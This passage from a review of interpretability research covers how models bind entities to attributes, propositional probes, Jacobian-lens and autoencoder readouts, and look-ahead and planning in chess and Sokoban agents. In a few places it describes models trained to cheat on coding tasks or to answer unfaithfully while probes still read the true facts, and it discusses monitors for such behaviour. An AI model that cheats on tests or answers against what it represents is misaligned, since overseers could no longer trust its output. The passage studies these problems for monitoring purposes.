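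The grid is also consistent with this account. It adds a number for the relation, which was unnecessary in earlier tests because each person or box had only one attribute. Zhou found something similar for facts such as "Alice loves Bob", where the final-token activation depended on both the fact and whether the answer to the question was the lover or the loved one.

Models can also find a place first and fetch the letter later when they answer multiple-choice questions. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) studied two models in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*. Immediately after the last option, probes could predict which option the model would choose, but only by its place in the list. When the researchers shuffled the letters A to D without moving the options, probes at that point failed to predict the new letter. Probes could decode the letter only in late layers, close to where the model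 had to give its answer.

### Variables that refer to other variables

In the Python programs that GPT-OSS solved, each value belonged directly to a named list. But a variable can also get its value from another variable:

b = 8

q = b

z = q

If a program sets b = 8, q = b and z = q, a model has to trace z to q, q to b and b to 8 to find the value of z. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer on 17-line programs with chains of up to four such steps, mixed with irrelevant assignments. After training, it answered more than 99.9% of new programs correctly.

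The researchers traced the number by changing it, for example from 8 to 3, and copying activations from the changed program into the original. If the network then answered "3", the copied activation carried the number. The number was at the "8" itself in the early layers, then at the "b" in "q = b", then at the "q" in "z = q", and finally at the end of the program. The network passed the number along the chain, and one attention head helped with both the second and third steps.

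When the number was on the first line and the chain had more than one step, the network often used a different method, copying the number straight to the end in the first layers. In four-step chains, the trace disappeared partway, so the account does not yet explain the longest chains.

### Objects in images

Vision–language models face the same problem when asked which object is to the left of another. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2-VL 7B images of three coloured squares in a row and asked for the colour of the square on one side of another. They then replaced the final-token activation with one from a run with a different image and question. In layers 20 to 22, this made the model name the colour in the original image at the position of the other run's answer. In later layers, it made the model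 name the colour from the other image. As with the drinks, the model seems to find a position first and then retrieve what is there.

Information about the objects' order comes mainly from the vision encoder, a separate network that turns the image into tokens before the language part of the model processes them. These tokens already contain the objects' positions. Exchanging only the tokens for the left and right squares did not reliably change the answer, but exchanging them together with strips of background did. Information about order is therefore spread across the image, whereas in text it is concentrated at a few tokens. When the researchers removed this information from the image tokens, the models did much worse but still beat guessing, because the language part formed its own record of the order in its middle layers.

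They then tried to correct mistakes on ordinary photographs by strengthening the directions that encode position in all image tokens. This corrected 40% of Gemma 3 4B's mistakes and 54% of a smaller Qwen model's, while strengthening random directions corrected 10% and 13%. They chose the strength separately for each photograph, which inflates the figures, but the gains persisted when they chose it on one set of photographs and tested it on another.

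### How training produces binding

Wu and colleagues found that the network trained on programs learned to follow chains only after two earlier stages. At first it learned only that the answer had to be a number, and was right about 12% of the time. Its accuracy then jumped to 56% because it had learned to give the number on the first line, or sometimes the second, where long chains often began. Much later, it learned to follow the chains. It kept the earlier shortcut, which is why it still copied numbers from the first line directly to the end.

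Zhou found a similar change of method in OLMo 2 7B, an open language model with published training checkpoints. After 5 billion tokens of training, the activations for questions depended on the person named, even when the facts came in the opposite order. By 42 billion tokens, they depended on the order of the facts. The model still answered only half the questions correctly at that point, so the representation appeared before the model could use it reliably.

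In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) tested which conditions lead to binding. They trained small networks on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the right answer is "tall", but used arbitrary tokens instead of words. To detect binding IDs, they edited the estimated tags and measured how often the answer switched to the other attribute. With varied training data, it switched every time. When each token had occurred in training only as an entity or only as an attribute, and the researchers reversed these roles in the test, the answer switched only 44% of the time. With a vocabulary of five tokens, it switched 23% of the time.

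The type of network mattered less. A simple network without attention also reached 100%, even though attention seems well suited to matching tags. Li and Webb conclude that varied data, rather than the transformer's design, is the main cause. This is convincing for their task, but each sequence had only two pairs, always in the same places, so a network could solve it with tags that only record fixed positions. Such tags would not be enough for long lists, where language models also rely on names and pointers to the answer.

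## Reading whole propositions from activations

If a language model tags the words that belong together, a probe can use the tags to write out the facts in a text. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) describes a probe that reads the activations for "Greg lives in Italy" and outputs LivesIn(Greg, Italy). Earlier probes had to start from a candidate fact. For example, Li, Nye and Andreas wrote out each possible state of a beaker as a sentence and used a probe to choose the one that best fitted the activations (*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, 2021).

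### Finding the words, then matching them

Feng and colleagues use texts that each give two people's names, countries, favourite foods and occupations. These come from fixed lists of 60 names, 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 occupations. The model is Tulu 2 13B, a version of Llama 2 tuned to follow instructions.

1. Four linear probes, one for each list, look for words at every token. Each word has its own direction, the average activation for that word minus the average for the whole list. The probe outputs the word whose direction gives the largest inner product with the activation, or "none" if every product falls below a threshold.
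2. For each country, food or occupation found, the method measures how strongly its activation is bound to that of each name, and picks the strongest match.
3. The list supplies the relation. A country always goes with LivesIn, and an occupation with WorksAs.

The method can output 60 × 71 = 4,260 statements using 131 word directions. Training a separate probe for each statement would require examples of all 4,260.

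### How to find the binding subspace

The second step needs a measure of whether two activations have matching tags. Comparing whole activations would not work, because the activation at "Greg" mostly encodes information other than its tag. The earlier work on binding IDs estimated the difference between the first and second tags. That difference is enough to swap the two tags, but it does not show which part of activation space the model uses for tags in general.

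Feng and colleagues start with a text such as "John lives in Spain. Mary lives in Singapore." They erase the binding by moving both names' tags to their midpoint, and do the same for the countries. This leaves the model at chance on who lives where. They then add a vector x at John and subtract it at Mary, and add a vector y at Spain and subtract it at Singapore. F(x, y) is the probability the model then gives to the right country, averaged over questions about both people.

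Suppose that x and y are single numbers and

F(x, y) = 0.5 + 0.3xy

Changing x alone has no effect, because the two countries still have the same tag. With x = 1 and y = 1, the probability of the right answer rises to 0.8. With x = 1 and y = −1, it falls to 0.2, because John's tag now matches Singapore's. The number 0.3 measures how strongly the two changes interact. It is the second derivative of F, taken once with respect to x and once with respect to y. For vectors, the same calculation gives a matrix:

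H = ∇ₓ∇ᵧF(x, y)

Each entry of H shows how strongly a change in one entry of the names' activations interacts with a change in one entry of the countries'. A standard decomposition of H gives a list of directions u₁, u₂, … with strengths σ₁, σ₂, …, and the researchers keep the strongest 50 out of 5,120. These span the binding subspace. The similarity of two activations s and t is then

similarity(s, t) = σ₁²(u₁·s)(u₁·t) + … + σ₅₀²(u₅₀·s)(u₅₀·t)

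To test the subspace, the researchers swapped this part of the activations between two names in texts about three people. They had computed H from texts about two people, but the swaps exchanged the right facts even when they involved the third person. Distributed alignment search (DAS), trained on the same kind of two-person text, found a subspace that worked for swaps between the first and second people but not between the second and third.

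DAS did even worse as part of the probe. The probe got all six facts right 97% of the time with the subspace from H, but never on the same texts with the 50-dimensional subspace from DAS. A subspace can therefore pass a swap test and still be useless for reading out which words belong together.

### When the probe and the model disagree

The researchers trained the probes only on simple template sentences. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite the facts as short stories and translate the stories into Spanish. For comparison, they asked Tulu directly about each fact. In the table, "overlap" is the number of statements that appear in both the output and the correct list, divided by the number that appear in either. If the correct list has six statements, an output with five of them and one wrong statement has an overlap of 5/7, or 0.71.

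| Text | Probe: all six right | Probe: overlap | Model's answers: all six right | Model's answers: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97% | 0.99 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Stories | 55% | 0.90 | 93% | 0.98 |
| Spanish stories | 26% | 0.78 | 40% | 0.78 |
| Templates, told to answer the opposite | 98% | 0.99 | 7% | 0.49 |
| Stories, told to answer the opposite | 55% | 0.90 | 4% | 0.48 |
| Spanish stories, model trained to answer wrongly | 9% | 0.68 | 0% | 0.00 |

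The probes transferred well to the stories, and many of their mistakes in Spanish came from single words. The food probe found the right foods in only 58% of Spanish texts. Matching words through a random subspace gave an overlap of about 0.3 on all three kinds of text, roughly what we would expect if half the attributes were matched to the wrong person.

In the last three rows, the model rarely or never gets all six facts right, and its answers overlap with the correct list much less than the probe's output does. Feng and colleagues conclude that the model can represent a text faithfully and answer unfaithfully. That is probably right, but these are easy cases. A model told to answer the opposite has to work out the true answer first, and the training on Spanish texts targeted only the answers to questions that followed each text. An overseer could also have read every fact in the text itself.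 A monitor would be more valuable if it could report a conclusion the model had reached but not written down.

A test of gender bias was harder. For example, a text might say that a nurse lives in Singapore and a CEO in Canada, and that the person in Singapore is male. When asked about the CEO's gender, the model tended to follow the stereotype. The probe showed much less bias but still some, so stereotypes seem to affect how the model links the words as well as how it answers. Dai and colleagues repeated this test using the directions of their grid of people and relations. This method matched gender to occupation correctly 95% of the time when the text fitted the stereotype and 94% when it contradicted it, better than the average results reported for the original probe.

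The binding subspace is also sensitive to order. The researchers tested the probe on passages such as "Alice and Bob are friends. The latter lives in Germany ..." The probe got both facts right 44% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 0% for matching the first name with the first country. In most failures, the probe assigned both countries to the same person, and requiring one country per person raised the score to 76%. This fits the finding that tags largely record the order of mention.

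### A vocabulary chosen in advance

Chalmers calls the attempt to recover such statements propositional interpretability. He describes its long-term aim as thought logging, which means keeping a running record of what a system believes, wants or supposes. A chess program's log might include the goal of winning and 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win. He finds Feng and colleagues' method promising but "highly regimented and far from open-ended", because it can output only statements built from words and relations that someone chose beforehand. A thought log would have to include propositions nobody had anticipated.

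The restriction also affects texts that use familiar words. The probe always pairs a country with LivesIn without checking which relation the text describes, so it can't output that Greg once visited Italy, or that he has never been there. Adding "deceives" to the list of relations would not be enough to make it report who deceives whom. The similarity measure is symmetric, so the probe could link the model with the user but could not identify which of them is the deceiver.

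Chalmers raises two further problems. Training a probe requires texts for which researchers know the facts, and these are much harder to find outside artificial examples. The method also treats every statement as a belief, and he sees no obvious way to extend it to goals. He suggests combining binding probes with sparse autoencoders, which find concepts without needing a list of them in advance.

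### Readouts without a list of labels

Two methods that Anthropic published in 2026 avoid the fixed list by using the model's own vocabulary. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which ranks the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

To build the lens, the researchers measure how a small change to an activation in a given layer would change the final-layer activations at the same token and at later ones. For one text, the answer is a Jacobian, the kind of table of slopes that Hernandez and colleagues used for single relations. Averaging over 1,000 texts gives one matrix J for each layer. Apart from a rescaling step, the scores for all the words are then

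scores = W J h

where h is the activation and W is the matrix the model normally uses to turn its final activation into scores for the next token. The averaging removes effects that depend on one particular text. Each row of WJ is a direction in activation space that belongs to one token of the vocabulary.

Gurnee and colleagues use these directions to define a "workspace", named after a neuroscience theory that a small part of the brain's information is available to many processes at once. The workspace part of an activation is the closest match that a few of these directions, usually at most 25, can produce with positive weights. It accounts for no more than 10% of the variation in activations but disproportionately affects what the model says and how it reasons. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider", which appears in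 neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that needed an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time.

The researchers also split the vectors for whole concepts into a workspace part and the rest. They asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. When they replaced the workspace part with that of another sport, the new sport was among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time. Replacing the rest of the vector had this effect 5% of the time, even though the rest contained about 93% of the variation.

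The lens can reveal signs of misbehaviour without a probe trained to find it. In models that researchers had trained to cheat on coding tasks, it showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of replies to ordinary coding requests. But it does not show how the words relate. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" leaves out how these concepts are bound together. They suspect that the workspace may have structure the lens misses.

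A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in prose instead of a list. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the method, which trains two language models together. One turns an activation into text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Anthropic explains that nobody knows exactly what an activation encodes, so a description counts as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

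A sentence can express "the model deceives the user", which a ranked list of words cannot. But the training rewards correct roles only to the extent that they help rebuild the activation, so a description that reverses them loses little reward if reversing the roles barely changes the activation. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that methods of this kind can produce confabulations, statements with no basis in the activation. Trusting such a description about who deceives whom would therefore require a test on sentences that differ only in their roles, since good reconstructions overall would not be enough.

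### Who treated whom?

Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, carried out such a test on the workspace. They did not include natural language autoencoders, though they propose that comparison as a next step. A list of words can't state a role, but the workspace might still encode one, for example through the strengths of its directions. The researchers used sets of four sentences like these:

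- "The doctor treated the lawyer."
- "The lawyer was treated by the doctor."
- "The doctor was treated by the lawyer."
- "The lawyer treated the doctor."

The doctor gives the treatment in the first two sentences and receives it in the last two. The doctor comes first in one sentence of each pair, so word order alone does not reveal the role. The main experiments used 2,400 sentences with three pairs of people (doctor and nurse, teacher and student, driver and passenger) and several grammatical constructions. They tested whether linear probes could predict the role of one chosen person from the activation at the end of the sentence. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

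| Probe reads | Qwen3.6 27B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full residual stream | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Everything except the workspace part | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Random subspace of equal rank | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| Workspace part | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

The random subspace controls for the number of directions. The workspace part uses only 16 at a time, and we would expect any 16 directions to contain less than the full stream, but it did slightly worse even than 16 random ones. The comparison is not exact, because the lens selects different directions for each activation while the random subspace stays fixed, which may make it easier to learn from. But more flexible probes, including one that could multiply entries as a tensor product might require, did not close the gap.

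Despite the high scores in the first two rows, the sentence-final probes had not found a general code for "the one who acts". When the researchers trained the probes on two pairs of people and tested them on the third, accuracy on the full residual stream fell from nearly 99% to 28.3%. The original probes may have learned only to tell "doctor treats nurse" from "nurse treats doctor", and so on for each pair.

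The probe probably failed to transfer because nothing at the end of the sentence indicates whose role it should report. For a familiar pair, it can learn to always report the doctor's role, but for a new pair it has no basis for choosing between the driver and the passenger. Transfer would therefore fail even if the model had a perfectly general code for roles. This doesn't explain why the score fell so far below 50%. Dawlah and colleagues attribute that to how they set up the probes, because the workspace part and the remainder also fell below chance.

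Reading the activation at the person's own token avoids the ambiguity. Probes at that token, tested on new pairs, scored 59 to 64% on the full stream and 51 to 52% on the workspace part. This supports the claim that the workspace lacks a general code for roles, but the gap between the two is much smaller here. The scores are also unstable because there are only three pairs. In Qwen, the random subspace scored 71%, higher than the full stream that contains it.

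### What happens when researchers edit the workspace

Dawlah and colleagues also tried to change the roles. For each person, they found the direction that most increased the model's odds of naming that person when asked questions such as "Who treated someone?", then pushed activations along it. This shifted the answers as intended in both Gemma models, which is unsurprising because they had chosen each direction for its effect on the answer. The push might make the model more likely to say "doctor" without changing the roles.

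To distinguish a general inclination to say "doctor" from a change of role, they compared sentences in which the doctor acts with sentences in which the doctor is acted on. In the lawyer example, the log-odds of "doctor" over "lawyer" averaged 8.6 when the doctor acts and −1.7 when the doctor is acted on, a gap of 10.3. A general inclination to say "doctor" would raise both averages equally without changing the gap. Making the model treat the doctor as the one who acts should narrow the gap, because it should have more effect on sentences in which the doctor is acted on.

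The gap did not narrow. In Gemma 3 27B, the strongest push moved the log-odds by 1.26 on average but widened the gap by 0.18. A control push, along the direction of someone who did not appear in the sentence, widened it by 0.22. The role direction had no larger effect than such controls in any of the three models.

This null result would be persuasive if the same kind of edit could change something else. To check, the researchers swapped the workspace directions of two people, such as the doctor and the nurse, which should have made the model name the other person. The probability of the other name changed by less than half a percentage point in every model, far below the five points they had required in advance. They accept that the edits may have been too weak to affect roles. They edited one token in one layer, whereas Gurnee and colleagues made their successful swaps at every token and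 across many layers. McCoy and colleagues also found that role edits in GPT-OSS often failed when they changed only the word's own token.

Ablation gave a different result in one model, Gemma 3 27B. When Dawlah and colleagues removed the ten strongest workspace directions at the person's token, its accuracy on questions about roles fell from 99% to 74%. Removing ten random directions barely reduced its accuracy, and the model still correctly answered 92% of questions about which person fitted a professional description. The effect also appeared with two other versions of the lens. Qwen's accuracy on roles fell only from 79% to 77%.

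The smaller Gemma's result is harder to classify. Its accuracy on questions about roles fell from 88% to 74%, but it also got worse at questions about professions, and the two kinds of question did not meet the comparison's requirement of equal difficulty. Dawlah and colleagues count this model as showing no damage specific to binding, but its result is better described as inconclusive. The larger Gemma was the only one of the three models tuned to follow instructions, so its result may reflect this tuning, its size or both.

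The damage does not show that the workspace encodes the role itself, because the model may use other information from the workspace to work out who acted. In the larger Gemma, the strongest lens words included "Passive" and "noun". Knowing that a sentence is passive reveals who treated whom only when combined with the order of the names.

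## Move sequences and plans in game-playing networks

A probe for a plan has to predict moves that have not happened yet, whereas a probe that reads "Greg lives in Italy" from a model's activations recovers something already in the text. In chess, a strong player's next few moves often follow from the position, so a probe might predict them from information about the current board even if the network computes only the next move. Games are a good place to test for plans because researchers know the rules exactly and can compare what a network represents with what it later does.

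### Look-ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is the strongest chess engine built on a neural network. It normally combines the network with a search that tries many lines of play. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network alone, which takes one position and gives each legal move a probability. Even without search, the network plays far better than most amateurs. It is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares like a token, so every square has its own activation. Unlike Othello-GPT, which has to work out the board from a list of moves, Leela receives the board as input.

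In one puzzle, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4, where the third move lands, should affect its decision to move the knight to g6.

Many chess positions don't require any look-ahead, so the researchers selected difficult ones. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a much smaller network did not. They also required the opponent's reply to be easy to predict, because otherwise the third move would be uncertain.

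They then made an altered copy of each position by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They chose alterations that made Leela drop the winning move but barely affected the smaller network, which should favour differences that only a more sophisticated method would detect. Finally, they ran Leela on the original position and patched in activations from the altered one, one square and one layer at a time.

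In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log-odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among 61 other squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55. This comparison left out the altered square and the square where the first move lands.

When the researchers patched attention heads one at a time, a head in layer 12 had an unusually large effect. It often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's, where the network uses it to choose the immediate move. The head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. Setting only the weight between the third and first moves' landing squares to zero lowered the log-odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

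The design of this head suggested a probe for the third move. The probe compares the activation h₁ at the first move's landing square with the activation h_y at every square y:

score for square y = (U h_y) · (V h₁)

U and V are learned matrices. Because they can differ, swapping the two inputs can change the score, unlike the distances of a structural probe. After layer 12, the highest score identified the third move's landing square 92% of the time. The same kind of probe trained on a copy of Leela with random weights reached only 15%, so the probe was not computing the move on its own.

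The patching results have another possible explanation. The altered board differs from the original in its current position as well as its best continuation. If the alteration lets a black piece guard h4, the activation at h4 might encode only that Black guards the square now. That would be enough to spoil the sacrifice on g6, without the network representing a future rook move.

A further experiment makes this less likely. Leela has dozens of attention heads that follow the moves of one kind of piece, including 29 for rooks. If the third move would put a rook on a square, the researchers stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of that square, except back to where the rook came from. In 60% of puzzles, this lowered the log-odds of the winning move by at least 1.5. Doing the same to the heads for other pieces, or at a random square, had little effect. The rook is not on that square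 yet, so the larger effect of blocking the rook heads suggests that the network is computing what a rook would do there.

However, the results depend heavily on the type of puzzle. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before selection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. Most effects were weaker in the other puzzles, where the single weight in layer 12 mattered less than the rest of that head's weights combined.

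### Longer lines and other moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) sorted puzzles by which moves land on the same square and extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. These counts include the opponent's moves, so the seventh move is the player's fourth. Probes predicted the fifth move's landing square less accurately than the third's. They did poorly on the seventh, but better than probes on a random network.

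Patching the fifth move's landing square had a strong effect when the opponent had just captured on the square where the player's third move landed, but almost none when the fifth move landed where the opponent had just moved. The third move showed the same pattern, and the head in layer 12 also carried information back from the fifth move. Leela therefore seems to reuse one mechanism at different distances. But the mechanism responds to certain arrangements of captures, so it could be sophisticated pattern matching, and Cruz accepts that the experiments cannot settle whether it is.

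Cruz also selected 609 positions with two good first moves, each with a probability of about one half. Patching the landing square of the third move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. This shows that later moves in both lines affect the probabilities of the first moves. It is weaker evidence that the network compares the lines, because the two first moves share most of the probability, so anything that makes one less likely tends to make the other more likely.

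Look-ahead does not always decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) applied Leela's output stage to the activations of earlier layers, which shows what the network would play if it stopped there. In thousands of puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not. Nearly half of these "forgotten puzzles" led to checkmate.

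They repeated the three tests of Jenner and colleagues on 8,648 forgotten puzzles and found broadly the same results. The probe for the third move reached 79%, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. The probe can therefore recover the continuation of a move even when Leela ends up rejecting that move.

The late layers seem to favor safe moves. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87% involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually chose a quiet move instead. To test this explanation, Sandmann and colleagues found a direction that makes the network give higher priority to reducing the opponent's threats, and subtracted it from the activations in layer 13. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, and random directions helped much less.

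Caution therefore probably contributes to the failures, but besides restoring solutions that Leela had already found, the edit let Leela solve 34% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Some of those solutions may have been present without being any layer's first choice, or less caution may be a better policy for puzzles, where the winning move is often a sacrifice.

### Concepts from AlphaZero's search

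Search can also supply the move sequences for an interpretability method. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for the ideas behind AlphaZero's plans, including ideas that human players don't have. AlphaZero is a DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself. Like Leela, it combines a network with a search through possible continuations.

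They contrasted a line of play that the search preferred with a worse line. They passed the positions from both through the network and looked for a vector v that gives higher scores to the preferred line. Among the vectors that satisfied these conditions, they chose the one with the smallest

‖v‖₁ = |v₁| + |v₂| + …

which favours vectors with few non-zero entries. Because the contrast covers a sequence of positions, v can represent what a line is trying to achieve. In one example, most players would continue an attack on the king's side by taking a pawn or piece with the rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen, in order to regroup on the other side of the board.

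The researchers discarded vectors that did not help them teach another AI system to choose better moves, and those whose content already appeared in human games. They then asked four top grandmasters to solve puzzles based on the concepts the remaining vectors represented. All four chose the same moves as AlphaZero more often after studying its moves in example positions.

The experiment suggests that the vectors capture ideas people can learn, although four players are too few to measure the benefit precisely. It provides less evidence about plans inside the network, because the move sequences came from the search program and a single vector can distinguish a good sequence from a bad one without representing the order of its moves.

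### Plans in Sokoban

The most complete evidence of planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that learned the game from rewards alone, with no built-in model of what its moves would do. Guez and colleagues introduced this type of agent in 2019 and found that it solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move.

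The agent is a recurrent network, so it keeps activations from one step to the next. Unlike Leela, which starts afresh with every position, it can carry a plan forward as it plays. It has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square, and it updates all three layers three times before each move. Each update is called a tick.

The researchers trained linear probes to predict two things about each square:

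- the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, if it ever does
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, if it ever does

The correct labels come from what the agent does in the rest of the level. A probe that read only the 32 activations at a square did far better than one that read the raw board at the same square. Adding the neighbouring squares helped the raw-board probe a lot but barely helped the activation probe. The agent therefore seems to store information about what will happen at a square in that square's activations.

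The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew over successive ticks, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often in several places at once. Sometimes a direct route appeared first, and a longer one replaced it when the direct route was blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the predictions steadily improved even though the board did not change.

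### Changing the plan but not the board

These results don't fully answer the objection that future moves follow from the position. The comparison with the raw board shows that the agent, rather than the probe, does most of the computation needed to find the route, and the improvement over time shows that this computation takes several ticks. But the agent might still compute its future route as a by-product and choose each move in some other way.

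To rule this out, researchers have to change the represented plan without changing the board. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its vector for the desired direction to a single square at the start of the long route. An edit succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The route was the agent's own path in half of the tests and a box's path in the other half. The table compares these edits with random vectors of similar length.

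| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's path: probe vectors | Box's path: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The short route was still the better one on the board, so the position alone cannot explain why the agent took the long one. The researchers had marked only the first step of the long route, and in their examples the agent's represented plan came to include the rest. Random vectors worked surprisingly often in most of the tests, but their success rates varied widely between vectors.

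One weakness is that the vector for "never" might partly mean "wall", since the agent never steps onto a wall or pushes a box off one. If so, the agent would still be planning, but around a wall that isn't there, and the edit would have changed its representation of the board instead of its plan.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem with a different edit. They trained their own agent of the same type and tested it on standard levels that are too hard to solve greedily. At a single square, they raised the probe's score for one direction to a chosen value and set its scores for the other directions and for "never" to zero. They then checked whether the next move changed to match.

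| Probe | Prediction score (F1) | Edits that worked | Positions where at least one new direction worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of boxes | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |

F1 combines the share of real moves that a probe finds with the share of its predictions that are right, and a perfect score is 100. The last column is a fairer measure of the probes, because the agent often did not make a push that would have made the level impossible to solve.

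The probe for boxes could predict at least 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened, but the edits show that the agent uses this plan. The probe for the agent's own path predicted moves fairly well, but edits made with it rarely changed them, which is what the objection would lead us to expect of a by-product. Even successful edits to the boxes' directions often had to continue throughout the level, because when the researchers stopped editing, the agent usually found a better plan and followed that.

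The agent also seemed to give itself time to plan. Early in a level, it sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. During these circles, the box probe's F1 score rose by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 at similar moments in other levels. Making the agent wait six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles.

### Reading the algorithm from the weights

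Edits show that a plan controls the agent's moves, but not how the agent makes the plan. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the planning process from the network's weights. They first found that they didn't need a trained probe. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square on the board. Many channels have a simple meaning, such as "if a box is here, push it right". The researchers called these path channels and identified 59 among the 96 channels in the three layers.

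To check these labels, they erased what selected channels had stored from earlier steps but let the network recompute those channels from the current board. Doing this to the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels and 41.3% for a random 37 of the path channels. The network therefore stores its plan mostly in the path channels, and the larger drop from erasing them is not just due to there being more of them.

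The network updates its channels with small grids of weights, called kernels, which it applies in the same way at every square. Some of these kernels encode where a push leads. Suppose a box is on square 1 of a corridor and its target is on square 4. To get there, the agent has to push it right from squares 1, 2 and 3. In simplified form, the "push right" channel develops as follows:

| | Square 1 (box) | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 (target) |
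|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the board | active | – | active | – |
| After extension | active | active | active | suppressed |

The network starts the path at both ends, using kernels that detect boxes and targets. A forward kernel then copies activity one square to the right, since a box pushed right from square 1 will be on square 2. A backward kernel copies activity one square to the left, since a box can reach square 3 from square 2. Other kernels connect channels for different directions, so that a path can turn a corner. These are weaker than the kernels that extend a path in a straight line, so the agent tends to turn only when it cannot continue straight.

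The same kernels remove dead ends. If a wall blocks the path, the network puts a negative value there, and the backward kernel carries it back along the path. This weakens the last few steps and allows another route to replace them. When two routes remain, the channels for different directions suppress each other at the square where the routes split, and only the stronger one stays active. In a level with two equally good routes, the researchers set the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, and both routes stayed active.

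Two boxes may also have to cross the same square at different times and in different directions. The network stores the later push in separate long-term channels until the first box has passed, and a short-term channel then takes over.

This account explains why the earlier probes were imperfect. A probe learns to use anything that helps it predict a move, including channels that merely correlate with the plan. By the measure in the last column of the earlier table, edits to the path channels for boxes worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the probe. For the agent's own path, they worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the probe. The 53.2% is probably too low, because these channels only matter when the agent is not pushing a box, and the researchers also tested them at other times.

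Researchers can also use the weights to predict how the agent will behave in situations it has never met. The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, and on much larger boards its long paths tended to fade. When the researchers multiplied the extension kernels by 1.4, the agent solved a 40-by-40 level. A probe could show that the path was fading, but it would not identify which weights to strengthen. The researchers also found the extension kernels and the competition between directions in four other networks that they trained independently.

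Whether this process counts as search depends on the definition. In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, predicting their outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They found no sign of such values but had little confidence in this negative result. The later paper compares the activity of the path channels to a value, since targets raise it, obstacles lower it and the network chooses the path with the strongest activity.

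However, this activity does not include the penalty for each step. The agent prefers short routes mainly because they are the first to connect a box to a target, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. They regard the agent as a real mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal by doing its own optimization. The evidence supports this view in that the agent builds and revises plans to reach targets, but it does not show that the agent calculates the reward of each plan and picks the best.

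### A language model in a grid world

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for similar plans in GPT-OSS-20b. The model received a grid with walls, written as text with one token per cell, and had to reach a goal one step at a time. It reasoned in writing before choosing each move. The researchers trained probes on activations from just before and just after this reasoning.

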